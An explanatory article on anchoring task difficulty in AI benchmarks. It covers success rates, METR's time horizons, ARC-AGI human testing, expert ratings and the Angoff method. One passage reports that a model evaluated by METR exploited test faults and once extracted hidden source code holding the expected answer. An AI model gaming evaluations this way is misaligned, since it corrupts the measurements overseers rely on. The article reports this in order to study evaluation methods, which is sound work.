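# How to anchor task difficulty when evaluating AI: human performance, expert ratings, item response theory and task features

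## What a difficulty anchor is and why evaluations need one

Developers, researchers and regulators judge AI systems largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. The usual result is accuracy, the share of items a system gets right. What an accuracy of 80% means depends on how difficult the items were, but difficulty has no agreed unit. To state how difficult an item is, an evaluator has to tie it to a reference, called a difficulty anchor. The anchor can be how people perform on the item, how hard an expert thinks it is, how AI systems perform on it, or what solving it requires.

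In an invented example, a test item asks for the yearly rate, to two decimal places, on a loan that charges 1% interest a month, compounded monthly (the answer is 12.68%). Thirty percent of adults solve it, along with 90% of accountants and 80% of the AI models tested, and its author rated it "hard". The item is hard for adults in general, easy for accountants, hard in its author's opinion and fairly easy by the AI results. Judged only by the work involved, which is one school formula, a twelfth power and some rounding, it might be level 2 on a quantitative reasoning scale from 0 to 5. None of these ratings is wrong, but a reader who sees only the word "hard" cannot tell which one it refers to.

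Each anchor has its advocates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human performance, stating the difficulty of software tasks in the hours an engineer needs. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) credits this choice with making comparisons between AI and people more meaningful, but objects that the human sample is very specific. Benchmark builders often use expert judgment, attaching labels such as "easy" or "level 4" as they write or annotate items. The research group Epoch AI works from AI systems' own results, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which derives the difficulty of whole benchmarks from models' scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses features of the task, grading each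 item against 18 written rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science.

A single benchmark can also mix anchors. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) describes Easy2Hard-Bench, a six-part collection with standardized difficulty ratings. The ratings come from human results for competition mathematics, programming contests and chess puzzles, and from language models' scores for the other three parts, which include grade-school mathematics. A high rating therefore means that a problem was hard for people in half of the collection and hard for language models in the other half.

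### Success rates, ratings and reference populations

The simplest measure of difficulty is the item success rate, the share of a stated group that solves the item. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, call it the item's p-value, which is unrelated to the p-value of a significance test. A higher value means an easier item.

A success rate is always relative to a group, called the reference population. The loan item has three rates because three groups attempted it. The same applies when all the test-takers are AI systems. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, computed success rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, from 66 models that predate November 2023. They computed rates on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, from 72 models released after June 2024. A large share of the MMLU-Pro items came out as very easy, but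 the second group of models was much stronger, so this does not show that the items are easier than those in MMLU. Jiang and colleagues warn that the two sets of figures are not comparable.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that an item's difficulty should depend on both how many systems fail it and how capable those systems are. This matters most when different systems attempted different items, because an item that only weak systems tried will look harder than it is. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty together, is designed to correct for this.

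A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same items that the AI systems attempt. The 30% and the 90% in the loan example are human baselines. The author's "hard" is a difficulty rating, which is a judgment made without measuring anyone's performance. The two are easy to confuse because both come from people. Ratings are far cheaper to collect, and an expert can rate an item that nobody has solved.

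### What an average score leaves out

Accuracy is an average over test items, so it depends on both the system and the mix of items. The table below gives invented figures for two systems and two tests of 100 items each.

| Difficulty level | System A solves | System B solves | Items in test 1 | Items in test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 90% | 98% | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 70% | 90% | 10 | 10 |
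| 4 | 30% | 70% | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 10% | 30% | 0 | 50 |

System B does better than system A at every difficulty level, but A looks stronger if we compare its 86% on test 1 with B's 55% on test 2. Giving both systems the same test corrects the ranking, but the size of the gap still depends on the test. B leads by 9 points on test 1 (95% to 86%) and by 25 points on test 2 (55% to 30%), because test 2 puts more weight on the difficulty levels where the systems differ most.

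Real benchmarks vary in this way. Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 of them, in fields from mathematics to medicine, and compared each with an even spread from its easiest item to its hardest. In 10 of the 25, matching the even spread would mean moving items by an average of at least a tenth of the range. They use an even spread only as a default for evaluators who have no view about which difficulties matter, and a test of routine office work could reasonably consist mostly of easy items. They also found that if a system improves only at difficulties where a benchmark has no items, its score may not change, however often the evaluator repeats the test. Test 1 has no items at level 5, so a system whose success rate at that level rose from 10% to 30% would show no gain.

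Each system's column gives its success curve. Success stays high over the easy levels, drops steeply through the middle levels and flattens out towards zero. By psychometric convention, a system's ability is the difficulty at which its curve crosses 50%. System A solves 70% at level 3 and 30% at level 4, so its ability is about 3.5; system B's is about 4.5. Both values stay the same on any test that has items near those difficulties.

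Zhou and colleagues make the same argument with a real model. On items that mainly demand knowledge of natural science, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B got 62% right, and its success rate fell to 50% at difficulty 4.3 on their scale. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items to the test would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave the ability estimate at 4.3.

A system with an ability of 3.5 has an even chance of solving items at difficulty 3.5 and better odds on easier ones, though it may still fail some of those. A user who needs 90% success can use the same curve to find the difficulty at which the system reaches that rate, which is level 2 for system A and level 3 for system B. METR's time horizon is likewise the difficulty at which a system reaches a chosen success rate, with difficulty measured by human completion time.

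The success curve also helps predict results on single problems, for which an average is nearly useless. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, averaged 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhou and colleagues point out that this figure gives no informed estimate for any one problem, even if we know that one problem is very easy and another very difficult. With a success curve and a difficulty level for each problem, we could make two quite different forecasts.

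All of this assumes that the difficulty levels are meaningful for the system being tested. If they are, the system should succeed less often as difficulty rises, which gives a simple check on an anchor. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators labelled 406 questions on Indian financial regulation as easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps, but accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of twelve models. With 64 hard items, chance alone can shift a score by five or six points, so some of this may be noise, but noise is a poor explanation for the other nine models.

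Annotators did better on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with human-assigned levels from 1 to 5. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that difficulty estimated from models' answers generally rises with the human level, with exceptions such as level 1 in geometry. Across several other datasets, though, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation between model-based and human-based measures of difficulty. Disagreement like that in the loan example is therefore common, and its size depends on the material.

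### Saturation

As systems improve, their average scores can also stop showing which system is better. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top systems and those systems are close to the highest score that seems achievable. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. However, their index measures only how close the top five scores are relative to the expected error, so some of the 29 may be benchmarks on which the leading systems all have similar, middling scores. Systems can also reach human level without saturating a benchmark, since two systems can both outscore people and still differ clearly from each other.

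A saturated benchmark has all its items on the high, flat part of the success curve. Items on the low, flat part are just as uninformative. Ho and colleagues note that GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. No single benchmark covers the whole range of model capability, and replacing an old benchmark with a harder one interrupts the record of progress unless the two share a common scale.

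The loss matters in practice because developers and governments use benchmark results to decide which systems need stronger safeguards. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates ability by having a language model compare pairs of transcripts of correctly solved items. These estimates had about a fifth of the error of estimates from the saturated scores alone. The researchers still needed harder items, with difficulties on a shared scale, to determine the true abilities.

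### Scales tied to a group and scales tied to a standard

A norm-referenced scale compares a result with a group's performance, as in "too hard for 70% of adults" or "solved by 80% of current models". A criterion-referenced scale compares it with a written standard, such as "requires compounding a rate over several periods". The National Education Policy Center cites the US National Assessment of Educational Progress as a criterion-referenced test, whose results show how far pupils meet set standards regardless of how other pupils perform.

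Norm-referenced scales are easy to interpret for anyone who knows the group, but they shift when the group changes. Human populations change slowly, whereas a population of AI models can turn over within a year, moving an unchanged item from the middle of the scale to the easy end. Criterion-referenced scales avoid this drift but lose comparability across subjects. Romero and colleagues give the example of short-term memory, which can be defined as the number of two-digit numbers a person can remember. This definition doesn't depend on how other people perform, but it provides no way to compare five remembered numbers with level 2 in some other ability.

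Their proposal combines the two, using a written rubric to define what the scale measures and human success rates to set the distance between levels. Each level is tied to the share of the world's population that would succeed, and each step up divides that share by a fixed factor. With a factor of 10, items that 10% to 100% of people solve fall between levels 0 and 1, and items that 1% to 10% solve fall between levels 1 and 2. If the 30% of adults in the loan example stood for the whole world, the item would be at about level 0.5.

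### Reliability and construct validity

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result. It has construct validity if it captures the property it is supposed to measure, which psychometricians call the construct. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* describes a hypothetical coding benchmark that is reliable but lacks construct validity. Its rankings barely change from run to run, but its items come from a popular tutorial website and the top models are those whose training data included that site, so the scores measure memory for particular solutions.

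Jiang and colleagues examined 1,000 short deduction puzzles in which a model has to infer, for instance, which animal a wolf called Emily fears. When they grouped the puzzles by which models solved them, they found three clusters that matched the animal named in the correct answer. Some models seem to have scored partly because they tended to answer "wolf". A difficulty scale built from those results would partly rank the puzzles by how natural each answer sounded.

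Difficulty anchors need both properties. Two experts can agree that the loan item is hard and both be wrong about who will fail it. The 80% success rate among AI models might stay the same in every rerun and still reflect how often worked examples of compound interest appear in training text. It would then be a poor predictor of success on a problem that needs the same reasoning in an unfamiliar form.

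### What evaluators use difficulty for

The right anchor depends on its purpose. An evaluator selecting items wants ones that separate the systems under test, and the most direct evidence is how similar systems performed on them. Human success rates can mislead, because an item that only 30% of adults solve adds nothing to the comparison if every current model solves it.

Comparing systems that took different tests requires a common scale, which can be built from existing AI results. Ho and colleagues fitted theirs to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without recruiting anyone. GPT-5's capability on this scale was about 2.6, a number they concede means little by itself. To express capability in human units, they had to bring in human data. They found that models' capability scores tracked the length of the tasks the models could complete, measured in human working time.

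Extrapolation is the most demanding use of a difficulty scale, because a forecaster needs the scale to hold beyond the best current system. Ho and colleagues suspect that their scale overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well. If every system fails an item, a scale built from AI results can show only that the item is harder than anything solved so far. An expert or a rubric can still give that item a definite level, but nobody can check the level against AI performance until some system begins to solve such items.

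## Measured human performance as the anchor

An evaluator can anchor difficulty in human performance by giving people the tasks and recording who succeeds and how long they take. Another team can repeat the test, and results such as "12 of 40 engineers fixed the bug" or "the fix took a typical engineer three hours" are in units that need no explanation.

Human units also connect a test to the work people do. If an AI system usually solves tasks that take a professional a day, an employer or a regulator can start to guess which work the system could take over. And the units stay much the same as AI improves, provided the people being measured work without AI help.

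### Success rates in the ARC-AGI tests

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded. Its puzzles are meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", in the words of *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on the Foundation's yearly competition. To check that the puzzles are easy for humans, the Foundation tests them on people before using them.

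In ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that 407 people took part in 515 sessions between November 2024 and May 2025. They came from varied occupations and worked alone at computers in a conference room, on tasks assigned at random. Each 90-minute session paid $115 to $150, plus $5 for every task solved. Participants attempted 1,848 test grids, many of which the designers then left out. The designers kept a task in the evaluation sets only if at least two participants had solved it within two attempts.

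The designers dropped every task that failed this rule, so the statement that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 means that at least one person could solve each remaining task. A typical participant could still score well below 100%.

The winning AI system in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the tasks. It used a small model, with 4 billion parameters, so its score is a poor guide to how well the best systems of the time could do. The Foundation suspects that leading models have since trained on large numbers of similar puzzles. One version of Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the numbering. If the Foundation is right, part of the later progress on ARC-AGI-2 comes from practice on this kind of puzzle, and we can't tell how much from the human results.

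ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that team members and then outside testers tried each game, and only games that met a standard for human performance went into the benchmark. The designers aimed for games that people can finish in about 20 minutes, and most take only a few minutes. In the Foundation's tests, people could solve 100% of the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1% as of March 2026. The AI figure doesn't cover models released later that year.

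The two percentages measure different things. The human figure is the share of games that people can solve. The AI figure is the benchmark's official score, which *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) calls relative human action efficiency. It compares the number of moves an agent needs to finish each level with the number needed by people who are new to the game. Only moves in the game count, not internal reasoning. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels carry more weight, and the penalty for using more moves than the human baseline is quadratic. An agent that uses twice as many moves gets a quarter of the credit for a level, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%. An agent can therefore finish some levels and still score close to zero.

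### Why success rates run out

Counting moves gives the Foundation a graded measure even on games that people can solve. Success rates stop distinguishing between items once nearly everyone succeeds. On average, people need about 30 seconds for a task from ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, though the two sets look equally easy if judged only by whether people can solve them.

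Larger samples help only up to a point. Suppose 95% of people can solve one item and 99% can solve another. If ten people try each, all ten will solve the first about 60% of the time and the second about 90% of the time, so the most likely outcome is a perfect record on both.

The same happens when nobody succeeds. If ten people fail an item, the true success rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). If 400 people fail it, the rate is probably below 0.75%, but it could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. Romero and colleagues propose a scale with one level for each factor of ten, which would put this item above level 2 with no upper limit.

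A success rate is most informative when it is near the middle of its range, but skilled professionals nearly always succeed at much of their ordinary work. Given enough time, a competent engineer will rename a file, fix a bug and build a small application, with success rates near 100% for all three. These tasks differ in completion time, taking seconds, hours and weeks respectively.

### How METR measures completion time

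Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's method, using 170 tasks from three suites:

- HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours.
- RE-Bench supplied seven research problems in machine learning, all rated at eight hours.
- SWAA, short for Software Atomic Actions, supplied 66 single steps that take between one and 30 seconds.

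One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes about 3 seconds. Writing a program that converts data between two formats, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Making a trading simulator run 30 times faster with custom code for a graphics processor takes eight hours. A program scores every attempt.

METR then pays baseliners, who are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, to attempt the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average, and top engineers would be faster. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current estimates, baseliners generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and are told to work as quickly as possible. Because they have no previous knowledge of the project, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task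 as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the code might need much less time.

METR used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, for the 2025 paper. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench and in 236 of 249 on the very short tasks. METR had no human results for 21 of the HCAST tasks and relied on researchers' estimates instead.

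The time assigned to a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people need 20, 60 and 180 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 87. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow attempt. In a later note for METR on the paper's limitations, one of its main authors estimates that ordinary averages would have made the times about 25% longer. Leaving out failed attempts also tends to make tasks look shorter than they are.

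RE-Bench's seven problems have no natural finishing point, so METR rates them all at eight hours. It counts an AI agent as successful if the agent matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Next, the AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent here is a model plus software that lets it use tools and work in steps. In the 2025 paper, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and METR recorded each attempt as a success or a failure.

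### From a success curve to a time horizon

For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human completion time. If t is the human time for a task, the predicted chance is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The fit determines two numbers, h and b. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time, so each doubling of the human time divides the odds of success by 2^b. Item response theory uses the same kind of curve, but METR fixes the difficulties in advance from human times instead of estimating them.

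To find the horizon at some other success rate p, set P(t) equal to p and solve for t:

t = h (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

Take an agent with h = 240 minutes and b = 0.6. For 80% success, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. Raising 0.25 to the power 1/0.6 gives about 0.099, and multiplying by 240 gives about 24 minutes. An agent with a four-hour horizon at 50% thus has a horizon of only 24 minutes at 80%. The rest of its curve looks like this:

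| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 90% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 40% |
| 40 hours | 20% |

This curve is flat. If b were 1, the 80% horizon would be an hour. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to b between about 0.8 and 1.

The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds for our agent, but that figure is unreliable. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Almost none of the tasks could be faulty, because if 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%.

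The 80% horizon has a weakness too, because the fitted curve has only two parameters, h and b. Suppose an agent improves only on very long tasks. The curve would become flatter, and h might rise from four hours to six while b falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The 80% horizon would then drop from 51 minutes to 36, even though the agent had not become worse at any task.

Tasks that take people about the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so a 50% chance of success at a given length is an average across tasks, not the chance on each one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

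### Successive estimates

The 2025 paper covered models from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, with 110 minutes. The horizon doubled about every 207 days over those six years (uncertainty range 166 to 240 days), with signs of a faster pace from 2024. Kwa and colleagues trusted this trend more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction. They extended the trend to predict a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

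In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. Most models received different estimates on the new suite. The estimate for o3 rose from 94 minutes to 121, the one for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214, and the one for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. Older models' estimates tended to fall and newer models' to rise, so the trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR suspects that the added tasks differ somewhat in kind from the old ones, in which case the two suites measure slightly different things.

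Human data were scarcest for the long tasks, where they mattered most. Only five of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. If those estimates were double the true times, horizons in that range would also be about twice too long, which equals roughly four months of apparent progress at the current pace. A re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports METR's greater confidence in the trend than in individual horizons. Various ways of allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but individual horizons were much less stable. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger baseliners to harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

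By spring, the best models were solving most of the suite. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In March, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

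When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimated horizon also depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR used only five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

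On November 20, 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

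| Version | Tasks of 8 hours or more | Doubling time | A leading model's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 14 of 170 | 207 days (since 2019) | o3: 110 minutes |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 31 of 228 | 131 days (since 2023) | Claude Opus 4.5: 5 hours 20 minutes |
| November 2026 update | much longer tasks added | about 110 days | GPT-6 Astra: about a working week |

The horizon grows a little over threefold each year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. Starting from a 40-hour week in November 2026, the horizon would reach one month by about the middle of 2027 at the faster pace, a year before the earliest date in the 2025 forecast.

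The difficulty scale behind the new figures has changed, though. It still uses human time, but Faisal reports that the completion times in the new suite are mostly estimates. This is understandable, since a single baseline for a month-long task would take an engineer a month, and one attempt per task would still be too few. But a "one-week" task in the new suite is often one that somebody thinks would take a week. The strongest argument for this anchor is that people's results are observed, and that is now true of only part of the scale.

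The update also includes work that has no automatic scoring. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers graded them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Completion time is hard to apply to such work because METR has to know when a person has finished, and for a research idea that is a matter of judgment.

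### What a time horizon does not mean

A 40-hour horizon means that an AI system has a predicted 50% chance of success on tasks that take *people* 40 hours. People often misread it as the length of time the system can run on its own. The horizon doesn't measure the system's own working time, and METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In 20 minutes, an agent could finish a task that takes a person four hours. Running for three days without solving a task that takes a person one hour would not raise an agent's horizon.

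An employer also cannot hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Our agent with the four-hour horizon would fail about 30% of one-hour tasks, and somebody would have to find the failures. METR suggests in its note that, where errors are costly or hard to spot, automation may be worthwhile only at success rates of 98% or more.

### What completion time measures besides difficulty

A task can take a long time because it is hard or because there is a lot of it. Copying 2,000 addresses by hand might take all day, but no single step is difficult. People also spend time reading long instructions, typing, waiting for programs to run and recovering their concentration when the work is dull. If an AI system can do such work quickly and without tiring, human completion time may overstate how hard the task is for it.

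METR says its tasks should be coherent pieces of work that nobody could easily split up. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could work on them at once. The same goes for searching a 10-million-word text for a few facts. For METR, a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones would understand.

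This deals with the most obvious kind of volume. It also fits a good reason for treating length as part of difficulty, which is that errors add up in a chain of dependent steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake will complete a 100-step chain only 37% of the time, even if every step is easy.

But even coherent tasks contain volume. An engineer who debugs a large system still has to read logs, look up documentation and type. METR says AI agents are fast partly because they look up fewer things and often write in one go what people write in several rounds. Some of the human time therefore goes to work that the agent barely has to do, and that share probably differs from task to task. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. We would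 expect this if much of the extra time were volume, but there are other possible explanations.

The same completion time can also represent different levels of difficulty for AI in different fields. The forum post *The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes METR's hope as an "omnibenchmark" that measures almost any model on almost any task in the common unit of human time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested part of that idea by applying the method beyond software, and found that horizons in many other fields also grew exponentially. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Since an hour of that work was much harder for these models than an hour of programming, reports of a horizon should state the field as well as the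 length.

Even within software, a horizon measured on test tasks may not apply to everyday work. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on those in METR's original suite. The author Ramez Naam estimated horizons for real work at 80% success from internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Faisal reports that Naam's estimates were about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, and that extrapolating from METR's chart gave estimates 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

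## Expert judgment as the anchor

Measuring human performance becomes impractical when tasks take weeks, so METR now relies mostly on estimates. An expert in the field can read such a task and judge its difficulty within minutes.

Experts can also judge the difficulty of tasks on which nobody will ever measure human performance. Only a handful of people may be able to attempt a problem in research mathematics, and no evaluator can ask volunteers to carry out a biological attack. A mathematician or a virologist can still rank such tasks by difficulty and identify the step that would stop most people.

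Experts can also explain why a task is hard, which a success rate cannot show. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) draws on months of reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents work through a computer's command line. Some agents fail because they can't work out an approach, and others because of what Bercovich calls clerical difficulty, such as typing a dollar sign in a field meant for a plain number. A table of results counts both as failures, but a reviewer who reads the task can spot clerical difficulty and fix it.

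### How experts rate AI tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, which OpenAI selected in 2024 with the help of 93 software developers. For each candidate problem, three developers estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to fix it, choosing from four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. Of the 500 problems, 196 fell in the shortest band and 45 in the two longest.

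The developers estimated times for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's baseliners start without that knowledge, so the same repair could be a 15-minute task on one scale and a two-hour task on the other. When Kwa and colleagues used the SWE-bench bands to measure time horizons, they got a doubling time of less than three months, compared with about seven months on METR's own tasks. They suspected that the developers had underestimated the time for easier problems more than for harder ones. If so, weaker models' horizons came out too short, which made the trend look too steep.

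Epoch AI's FrontierMath rates the difficulty of its mathematics problems in three ways. The background rating runs from 1 (high school) to 5 (research level). Creativity is the number of hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and execution is the number of hours needed to compute the answer after that. Two problems can therefore both take 12 hours for different reasons. One might need ten hours to find the ideas and two to compute the answer, while the other needs two hours for the ideas and ten for the computation. METR's completion times would not distinguish these problems, though the second would probably be easier for a model that writes code quickly.

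Terminal-Bench sets a difficulty threshold instead of rating tasks on a scale. The rules for its third version reject a task if an average undergraduate could solve it within a few days, which excludes typical course projects such as a simple compiler. Bercovich considers human experts a reasonable starting point but not sufficient, because an agent can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, and then get stuck in a text editor that people find straightforward. Bercovich therefore wants task authors to run several leading models and show that the models' failures are interesting. Many tasks that seemed hard enough for the second version would now be too easy, so the experts' standard for "hard" has risen as models have improved.

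### The Angoff method

Exam boards have used expert judgment more formally for decades to set passing scores. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a training text from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, defines the passing score as the lowest score at which a candidate counts as competent, or gains a licence or admission. The Angoff method is one of the most common ways to set it. The psychometrician William Angoff described the usual version in a footnote in 1971.

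Each judge imagines a group of candidates who are only just good enough to pass, and estimates what percentage of them would answer each item correctly. In this invented example, three judges rate a test of five items:

| Item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 4 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Expected score | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

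*Comparing small sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut scores* explains that the exam board adds up each judge's estimates, averages the totals and rounds the result if necessary. The average here is 3.07, so the passing score is 3 out of 5.

Judges can often revise their estimates. *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* describes this process for vocational exams from the British board OCR. Judges first make estimates alone at home, then meet to discuss how difficult the items seem, and can then make a second round of estimates.

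The Angoff question is more precise than a label such as "hard" because experts must estimate what share of a specified group would get an item right. A benchmark builder could use the same kind of question for AI tasks, for instance by asking what share of newly qualified engineers would complete each one. The estimates would be in the same units as a human baseline, so anyone could later check them by having such engineers attempt the tasks.

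### Order and level

Judges can rank items correctly by difficulty and still misjudge how difficult they are. Suppose the three judges rank every item correctly, but barely competent candidates score 20 percentage points lower on each one than the judges expected. These candidates would average about 2 marks instead of 3, and most would fail a test they ought to pass.

Psychologists use *resolution* for accuracy about order and *calibration* for accuracy about level. *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* examines both. In its four experiments, participants studied trivia questions and estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer. The paper reports that people's own knowledge consistently contaminates their estimates of what others know.

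In *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, Impara and Plake (1998) asked 26 sixth-grade teachers, who saw their students' work every day, to predict how those students, 724 in total, would do on a 50-item science test. The teachers were more accurate about the whole group than about borderline students, but not very accurate about either. This is a problem for the Angoff method, which depends on estimates for the borderline group. A year earlier, the same researchers had reported that teachers estimated the relative difficulty of items very well, but not the absolute difficulty.

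Expertise can make estimates of a task's difficulty level less accurate. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds had people predict how long beginners would need for simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving a voicemail message. According to the online-course company OpenSesame, the more expertise people had, the more they underestimated these times. The experts broke the process into as many steps as beginners did, so their error came from misjudging how hard each step would be for a beginner. Hinds suggested that people with intermediate skill might make better predictions than experts.

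Experts sometimes get the order of difficulty wrong as well. Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino, in *Expert Blind Spot Among Preservice Teachers* (2003), asked 48 trainee teachers which algebra problems students would find difficult. Those with more advanced mathematical training were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve word problems. Students' results showed that many can reason through a short story about wages or prices before they can solve the same problem in symbols, even though the equation looks easier to somebody fluent in algebra.

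These studies are about teachers and students, not engineers who rate tasks for AI benchmarks, but the risk is similar when a specialist estimates how a less specialized person would do. An evaluator needs only a ranking of tasks to see whether a system fails more often on harder ones, but must know how difficult the tasks are in absolute terms to claim that the system can do work that takes a professional a full day.

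### What improves the ratings

Warnings and reminders do little to reduce experts' underestimates. Hinds asked experts to think back to when they were learning and gave them a list of problems that beginners run into, but neither helped. Other researchers explicitly warned people about the curse of knowledge, and that didn't help either.

Data on actual performance works better. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008), in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, ran three experiments on time estimates. In the first two, students learned how long a similar task had taken them before, then predicted how long they would take to count sheets of paper or write an essay. In the third, people recruited in places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades learned other people's average time instead. Predictions became more accurate in all three. Roy and colleagues argue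 that people misremember how long past tasks took and base their predictions on those memories, which a measured time corrects.

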